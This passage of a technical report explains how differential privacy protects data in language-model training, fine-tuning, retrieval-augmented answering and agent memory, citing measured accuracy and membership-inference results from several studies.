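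The alternative is to protect everything a person contributed as one unit. A developer can keep at most k records per person and add enough noise to hide all k. Or the developer can sample people instead of records at each training step, average the gradients from each person's texts and clip this average, which puts the same limit on each person's influence. Sinha and McKenna say that user-level protection would be the better choice where it is clear which data belong to whom. Text from the web rarely comes with labels that show this.

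Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model on up to ten emails per sender to measure how much user-level protection worsens its predictions. Their measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity was 19.5 without privacy, 28.5 at an epsilon of 8 and 35.2 at an epsilon of 1. The second method did slightly better at an epsilon of 1 (34.0) and slightly worse at 8 (29.9).

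Neither method fully protects someone who appears in other people's texts. If three colleagues write about Anna's illness, removing all of Anna's own emails leaves the information in the dataset.

### What private fine-tuning costs

Few organisations could afford to pretrain a model like VaultGemma, but many could apply DP-SGD when they fine-tune a public model on their own records. The model has already learned the language, so it has less to learn from the noisy updates. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning records. Anything the model memorised in pretraining stays exposed, and Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. Conversely, fine-tuning VaultGemma with ordinary methods would leave the new records unprotected.

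To measure the loss of accuracy, Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 about AI and 231 about science that were too recent to be in GPT-J's original training data. The model wrote its own versions of these articles from their titles, and the table shows what share of its claims the real articles supported.

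| Training | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuning without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuning with epsilon 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuning with epsilon 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Fine-tuning without differential privacy raised the score on AI articles by 4.8 percentage points. At an epsilon of 16, only 0.9 points of this gain remained, and at 8 none did. The gain on science articles was similar, but about a third of it remained with differential privacy, probably because GPT-J's earlier training had covered many of the concepts. The differences are small, and the one between no privacy and an epsilon of 16 on AI articles was not statistically significant. Human reviewers saw a larger effect. In a sample of the better AI articles, they judged that the sources supported 54% of the non-private model's claims but only 32% at an epsilon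 of 16.

The private models often wrote false facts in place of the ones they had failed to learn. Noise spreads a model's next-token probability over more alternatives, some of which are wrong. Low perplexity can hide these errors. The model with an epsilon of 16 often had a lower perplexity on the science articles than the non-private one, but got fewer facts right. Private fine-tuning didn't noticeably damage GPT-J's existing knowledge.

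Ramesh and colleagues also tested how often a new fact must appear in training data before a model learns it. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an epsilon of 13 or less, it failed to learn even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. The test used only 30 different facts, and private training works much better with large datasets, so these numbers don't apply to a big company's archive. The results suggest that private fine-tuning suits tasks that depend on style or common patterns better than tasks that depend on rare details.

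A hospital, for example, might use differentially private training to teach a model how discharge letters are structured. It would be a poor way to teach the model about a rare drug interaction that only two notes mention, because the guarantee is meant to hide details found in only one or two records, including useful ones.

### Does a large epsilon protect anyone?

An epsilon of 8 is common in research on private fine-tuning, although it rules out almost no attack at a false-positive rate of 1%. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* that an attacker who starts with even odds can guess membership correctly at most 1 / (1 + e^−ε) of the time. That limit is 52.5% for an epsilon of 0.1 but 99.9% for an epsilon of 7, so they call the guarantee essentially vacuous from 7 upward. Companies nevertheless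 use such values, and the strongest known attacks have often failed against models trained with them.

Lowy and colleagues explain this by what a real attacker doesn't know. The formal guarantee covers an attacker who knows every record except the target's. The researchers instead consider one who knows only a pool of people twice as large as the dataset, from which the developer drew the records at random. This attacker's uncertainty about the other records helps hide the target. For a simple procedure that picks one option from a list, they found cases in which an epsilon of 7.5 protected against this attacker as well as an epsilon of 0.1 protects against one who knows all the other records.

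This explanation is plausible, but it isn't a new guarantee for language models. The favourable cases depended on the data, and protection was weaker when some people in the pool differed greatly from the rest, as a patient with an unusual history would. An insider, such as an employee who helped to assemble the dataset, may also know far more than this attacker. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested an attack that examines a model's parameters and reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that the practical benefits of a large epsilon "cannot be taken for granted".

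Newer tests on language models partly support both sides. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia 1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, in four different ways and ran two attacks. The simpler attack uses the base model as a reference, while the stronger one, RMIA, uses a model the attacker has fine-tuned on similar data. The table shows the average AUCs.

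| Attack | Fine-tuning data | No privacy | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model as reference | Unlike the pretraining data | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Base model as reference | Like the pretraining data | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| RMIA | Unlike the pretraining data | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| RMIA | Like the pretraining data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

At an epsilon of 8, the simple attack did little better than guessing, while RMIA still worked fairly well. An operator who tried only the simple attack would have concluded that the model was safe.

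The RMIA figures need caution, however. Lowy and colleagues' formula for even odds also limits the AUC, so at an epsilon of 0.1 no attack should exceed about 0.525, but RMIA averaged 0.61 and 0.64. Either the training didn't provide the stated guarantee or, more likely, the test picked up differences between members and non-members unrelated to training. The same problem may also have inflated the results at an epsilon of 8.

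Marek and colleagues conclude that, at the same epsilon, data are more exposed when they resemble the pretraining data. The simple attack shows this tendency only weakly. Among their four methods, LoRA generally leaked less than full fine-tuning, as it did without differential privacy.

On this evidence, an epsilon of 8 is much better than no noise, and it probably protects most people from an outsider with ordinary resources. But that protection depends on which attacks exist, and differential privacy is meant to remove that uncertainty. An organisation that needs to promise its clients a limit should choose an epsilon of about 2 or less for each person, and accept that the model may learn too little to be worth training.

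### Testing the guarantee with canaries

The accountant's epsilon is an upper limit on leakage only if the software clips every gradient and adds the right amount of noise. A programming mistake could remove the protection without changing how the model behaves. Audits check for this by attacking the model and calculating how much it must have leaked.

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, describe how such an audit works. The developer creates two sets of canaries from the same source, plants one set in the training data and keeps the other back. After training, the developer scores every canary by how much more probable fine-tuning has made it, and sees how well the scores separate the two sets. Rearranging the limit on membership inference gives

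ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

If the test finds 30% of the planted canaries at a false-positive rate of 1%, epsilon must be at least ln 30, or about 3.4. A developer who believed it was 2 would know something had gone wrong. A real audit also has to allow for sampling error. With 3,000 held-back canaries, the number Mitchell and colleagues used, even an attack that raises no false alarms could have a true false-positive rate of 0.1%, so the audit can't show that epsilon is above about 7.

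The result depends heavily on the canaries. Ordinary text leaves a weak trace, while strings of random tokens may be too strange for a small adapter to learn. Mitchell and colleagues had a language model write imitation emails at a raised temperature, which produces odd but mostly coherent text. This method doesn't require access to the private emails, so the developer can read the canaries and plant them several times without exposing anyone. The researchers recommend planting them in the training run for the model that the developer will release.

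They also designed an audit for synthetic text, in which the developer fine-tunes a second model on the text and tests it for the original canaries. This audit detects faint influences spread across the whole collection, and it was more sensitive than the word-pair counts that Meeus and colleagues used.

An audit can prove that a model leaks but not that it is safe, because it gives only a lower limit on the leakage. *UniAud* (2025) cites audits of training with a proven epsilon of 4. The best earlier audits that used only the model's outputs found a lower limit of about 1.3, and those with access to its internals found about 2.2. The true leakage could be anywhere between these limits and 4. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), canaries optimised for image models raised the lower limit to several times what earlier audits had found.

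Audits that train many models find more leakage, but for a large language model, a developer can usually afford only a single training run. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports that single-run audits remain weaker, even after improvements that keep the canaries from interfering with each other. Free software makes the basic steps of private training and auditing easier to get right. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* presents a library with tools for clipping, noise, accounting and auditing, and Google used parts of it to train VaultGemma.

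### Prompts remain unprotected

Private training does not protect the prompts that people send to the finished model, because it adds noise only while the model learns from its training data. If someone asks VaultGemma about a symptom, another customer could still probe a shared prompt cache for the question, a network observer could measure the encrypted answer, and the operator could keep a copy of both.

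The same applies to documents that a system copies into the prompt. If a clinic connects VaultGemma to its patient files, the epsilon of 2 covers the web pages in Google's training data but not the clinic's records. Protecting the records requires adding noise when the model answers.

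## Differential privacy when a model answers from private documents

Private training doesn't cover records that a model reads only when it answers, such as notes that staff add to and delete from a clinic's document store every day. In-context learning poses the same problem, because an operator puts a few solved examples into the prompt for the model to imitate, such as past complaints labelled with the department that handled them. To protect such records, developers add noise to the answers or to a substitute copy of the records.

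### Voting on each token

Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, build each answer by a series of votes:

1. The system fetches the most relevant documents, for example 50, and divides them at random into groups. In the tests, each group was a single document.
2. The model reads the question with one group at a time and proposes the next token of the answer from each.
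3. The system counts the proposals, adds noise to the counts and releases one token.
4. It adds this token to the answer and repeats the vote until the answer is complete or the privacy budget, the total epsilon allowed, is spent.

A document can change only one vote per token, so a moderate amount of noise hides its influence. A common way to add the noise is to draw the token at random, with probability proportional to e^(ε × votes / 2). Suppose ε is 1 for each token, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and the question is which drug doctors gave for an infection. The model proposes "penicillin" from 30 of the 50 groups of documents, the name of an experimental drug from the one group that holds the only note about it, and a different word from each of the other 19.

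The system then releases "penicillin" 98% of the time and the experimental drug about once in 2 million tries. If the note weren't in the store and its group produced another vote for "penicillin", the drug's name would appear about once in 5.4 million tries. The two chances differ by a factor of 2.7, just within the limit of e¹ = 2.72. The answers will therefore almost never show a trace of the note, whether the reader is an attacker or a doctor who needs it.

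Many documents have to agree before a fact appears reliably. In this example, a word with 22 votes would appear 54% of the time, but one with 10 votes would appear only 0.3% of the time because the other words in the vocabulary together outweigh it. Koga and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting the draw to a short list of tokens. They still left out test questions with fewer than 20 relevant documents because they expected the method to fail on them.

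Every vote uses up some of the privacy budget, so it can run out before a long answer is finished. When asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, the basic system ran out after "The Great Gatsby is a". An improved version first checks whether enough groups agree with the token the model would write without any documents. If they do, it writes that token and saves the budget for words that depend on the documents. With OPT-1.3B, a small older model, and an epsilon of 10 for each answer, the improved version answered 57% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 49% for the basic one.

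### How privacy loss adds up

An attacker can combine what many answers reveal, as the Interrogation Attack does with 30 questions per document. The simplest way to account for this is to add up the epsilons, so 100 answers at an epsilon of 0.1 each give a total of 10. The advanced composition theorem gives a tighter limit for k answers:

total epsilon = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

Here δ′ is added to delta. With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the two terms are 4.80 and 1.05, so the total ε is about 5.9. This is less than 10, the sum of the 100 separate ε values, because the small losses partly cancel out when some answers happen to point towards a record's presence and others away from it.

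A total of 5.9 is still weak protection, since it allows an attack to find nearly all members at a false-positive rate of 1%. To keep the total at 2 for 100 answers, the operator could use just under 0.04 for each.

Written answers involve far more privacy loss than that. Zhang (2026) points out in *From One Query to Many*, a survey of private retrieval, that the advanced composition theorem gives no advantage once each answer has an epsilon of 0.69 or more. Even the best possible general bound lowers the total epsilon for 100 answers only from 100 to about 83.5 at an epsilon of 1 each, and from 200 to 199.6 at 2 each. At 10 each, the total is still practically 1,000.

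### Private in-context learning

The voting method for language models started with tasks with only a few possible answers. Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, had GPT-3 Babbage classify texts using private examples. Choosing a label takes only one round of voting. For each question, the system also drew a small random sample from up to 8,000 examples and divided it into ten groups of four. Most examples aren't used for a given answer, and an attacker can't tell which ones are, so each answer weakens the privacy guarantee less.

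One budget therefore covered 10,000 questions. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

| Task | No examples | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 3 | Voting without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review (SST-2) | 86.6 | 92.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| Topic of a news item (AGNews) | 52.6 | 75.5 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 23.0 | 24.5 | 26.4 | 26.3 |

Privacy cost little accuracy at an epsilon of 3. On TREC, the examples barely helped this model even without noise.

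For longer answers, Wu and colleagues had the model write a full answer from each group, then privately released the keywords that many answers shared. The model wrote the final answer from these keywords. On 100 questions about documents, the final answers scored 59.9 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers at an epsilon of 1, compared with 62.4 without noise and 19.1 without examples. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies the same idea to document stores.

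### Answering many questions from one store

Random sampling works poorly for a document store because each question needs particular documents. If 50 documents are relevant and the system samples a tenth of the store, only about five of them are available for the vote. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives every document its own privacy budget. Its system, MURAG, uses up budget only for documents whose relevance to a question exceeds a threshold. A hundred questions on unrelated subjects can then use no more of each document's budget than one question would. MURAG answered 100 questions with a total epsilon of 10, whereas answering each question privately and adding up the epsilons took more than 1,000 to reach similar accuracy.

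*Only Pay What You Must Spend* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reduces the privacy loss further with SparsePay-RAG. This method sorts the documents by public topics and limits how often questions can use each topic. It consults documents only when the model is unsure of the next token, and adds noise only to the difference the documents make to the model's prediction. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to general-knowledge questions with Wikipedia as the document store. Each epsilon covers 100 questions.

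| Model | No documents | MURAG, epsilon 1 | MURAG, epsilon 10 | SparsePay-RAG, epsilon 1 | SparsePay-RAG, epsilon 10 | Documents without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 31 | 17 | 39 | 40 | 51 | 60 |
| Mistral 7B | 78 | 66 | 76 | 75 | 78 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79 | 63 | 78 | 83 | 85 | 85 |

Private retrieval clearly helped the weakest model. The two stronger models were probably trained on Wikipedia, so the documents added little, and a four-point difference is only four questions. A hospital's files would be new to any model, so they could help more. In a test on conversations between patients and doctors, the similarity of Llama's answers to the doctor's was 0.78 without documents, 0.81 with SparsePay-RAG at an epsilon of 1, and 0.83 with unprotected documents.

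#### When the budget runs out

MURAG stops using a document once its privacy budget runs out, which happened after a single use in the main tests. Zhang calculates that a document relevant to one question in 100 has an even chance of lasting about 70 questions, while one relevant to a quarter of questions has an even chance of lasting fewer than three. A store therefore loses its most useful documents first, and someone who repeats a question may get a worse answer the second time.

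When a document's privacy budget runs out, the service should answer from public sources or the model's general knowledge. It can also reuse answers it has already released, which causes no further privacy loss. It shouldn't reset the budgets every month, because an attacker can keep the old answers. It also shouldn't tell users which documents have exhausted their budgets, since this would reveal that those documents exist. A new document can start with a full budget, which suits a store that changes daily. But a revised document should inherit the original's remaining budget, because it repeats most of the same facts.

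#### What the guarantee leaves out

These budgets apply to each document separately, so the guarantee is weaker for a person who appears in several. By the basic rule for groups, a patient with 20 notes at an epsilon of 10 each has a total epsilon of 200. The guarantee also covers only the text of the answers. Zhang shows that a service breaks it by displaying its sources, because only documents in the store can be listed. Sun and colleagues warn that response times may still depend on which documents the system fetched.

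In tests, the protected systems leaked less than their privacy guarantees allow. On the medical conversations, MURAG at an epsilon of 10 lowered the AUC of the Interrogation Attack from about 0.6 to 0.5, and SparsePay-RAG at an epsilon of 1 lowered it from 0.717 to 0.503. The guarantees alone would allow AUCs of up to 0.99995 and 0.73, respectively. However, the attack was weak on these conversations even without protection, so the tests provide little evidence about stronger attacks.

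### Protecting an agent's memory

Voting doesn't work for an agent's memory of one user, because no other records can confirm the facts in it. *DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a meal-planning app that asks a user's agent for advice. The app can't read the agent's memory, but it can infer that the user has diabetes if the advice repeatedly takes blood sugar into account.

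In DP-MemView, a trusted program reads the memory and chooses from a fixed list of general instructions, such as "give advice suited to someone watching their blood sugar". The choice is random but favours instructions that fit the memory. The model that writes the answer receives only the instruction, not the memory. Each sensitive attribute, such as diabetes or debt, has its own privacy budget, and the program switches to a neutral instruction when a choice would exceed it.

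Kim and colleagues built 320 pairs of invented memories that differed only in the entries about one attribute. A classifier tried to tell from 16 answers which memory of a pair the agent had. Across three models with a total epsilon of 2, its AUC was between 0.46 and 0.54, compared with 0.84 to 0.94 when the model read the memory directly. The differentially private answers scored 0.51 for suitable personal advice on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as answers with direct access (0.49 to 0.53). Answers with only neutral instructions scored 0.38 to 0.43.

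The random choice sometimes produces diabetes advice for users with no sign of diabetes, which keeps the app from drawing firm conclusions. Each budget allowed only three choices before the neutral instruction took over. The guarantee fails if the operator overlooks a memory entry that hints at the attribute, such as a regular order for glucose tablets.

General instructions can't supply exact details, such as a delivery address. For these, *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) proposes storing private values separately from the searchable memory and restoring them only when the task needs them and the user has agreed. This controls who receives a detail but adds no noise.

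### Making a private copy once

An operator can also use the whole privacy budget once to generate a synthetic copy of the records, then answer every question from the copy. Epsilon then stays the same for any number of questions, as long as the system never reads the original records again.

*Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation* (Tang, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to generate synthetic examples for prompts with differential privacy. At an epsilon of 1, GPT-3 Babbage identified the type of a question 50.7% of the time with synthetic examples, compared with 50.6% without the privacy protection and 35.4% with no examples. For news topics, however, examples the model invented without private data gave higher accuracy (68.0%) than the private synthetic ones (64.1%). An operator should therefore try invented examples first.

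Documents are harder to replace with synthetic text, which tends to preserve their general character but lose the facts. To address this, *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) presents DP-SynRAG, a system that groups documents by shared keywords before the model writes a synthetic text for each group. In most tests on three datasets, it outperformed methods that add noise to every answer.

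According to Zhang, DP-SynRAG's reported guarantee has an epsilon of 10 and a delta of 10⁻³. That delta is large enough to permit a method that publishes about ten documents outright from a store of 10,000. In the MURAG tests, synthetic documents from a different generator often led to worse answers than no documents at all, even at an epsilon of 200. This was probably because the generator imitated the overall mix of texts instead of preserving facts.

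A synthetic copy suits an archive better than a store that changes daily, because every new copy uses the old documents again and adds to their privacy loss. If an operator makes a copy each day at an epsilon of 1, a note that stays in the store for 30 days reaches a total epsilon of 30 by simple addition.

### Which uses suit these methods

Noisy answers suit questions about patterns that many records share, such as which side effects patients often report or how support staff usually fix a billing error. Sorting complaints by department works especially well because a label needs only one vote and the examples can come from a random sample.

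These methods don't work for looking up one person's file. The answer to "What dose is Anna taking?" is in one record, and a system that reliably gives the right dose also reveals that the record exists. Anna's doctor should get the file through an ordinary permission check, without noise. The noisy version is for people who are allowed to learn from the clinic's records as a whole but have no right to read any of them.
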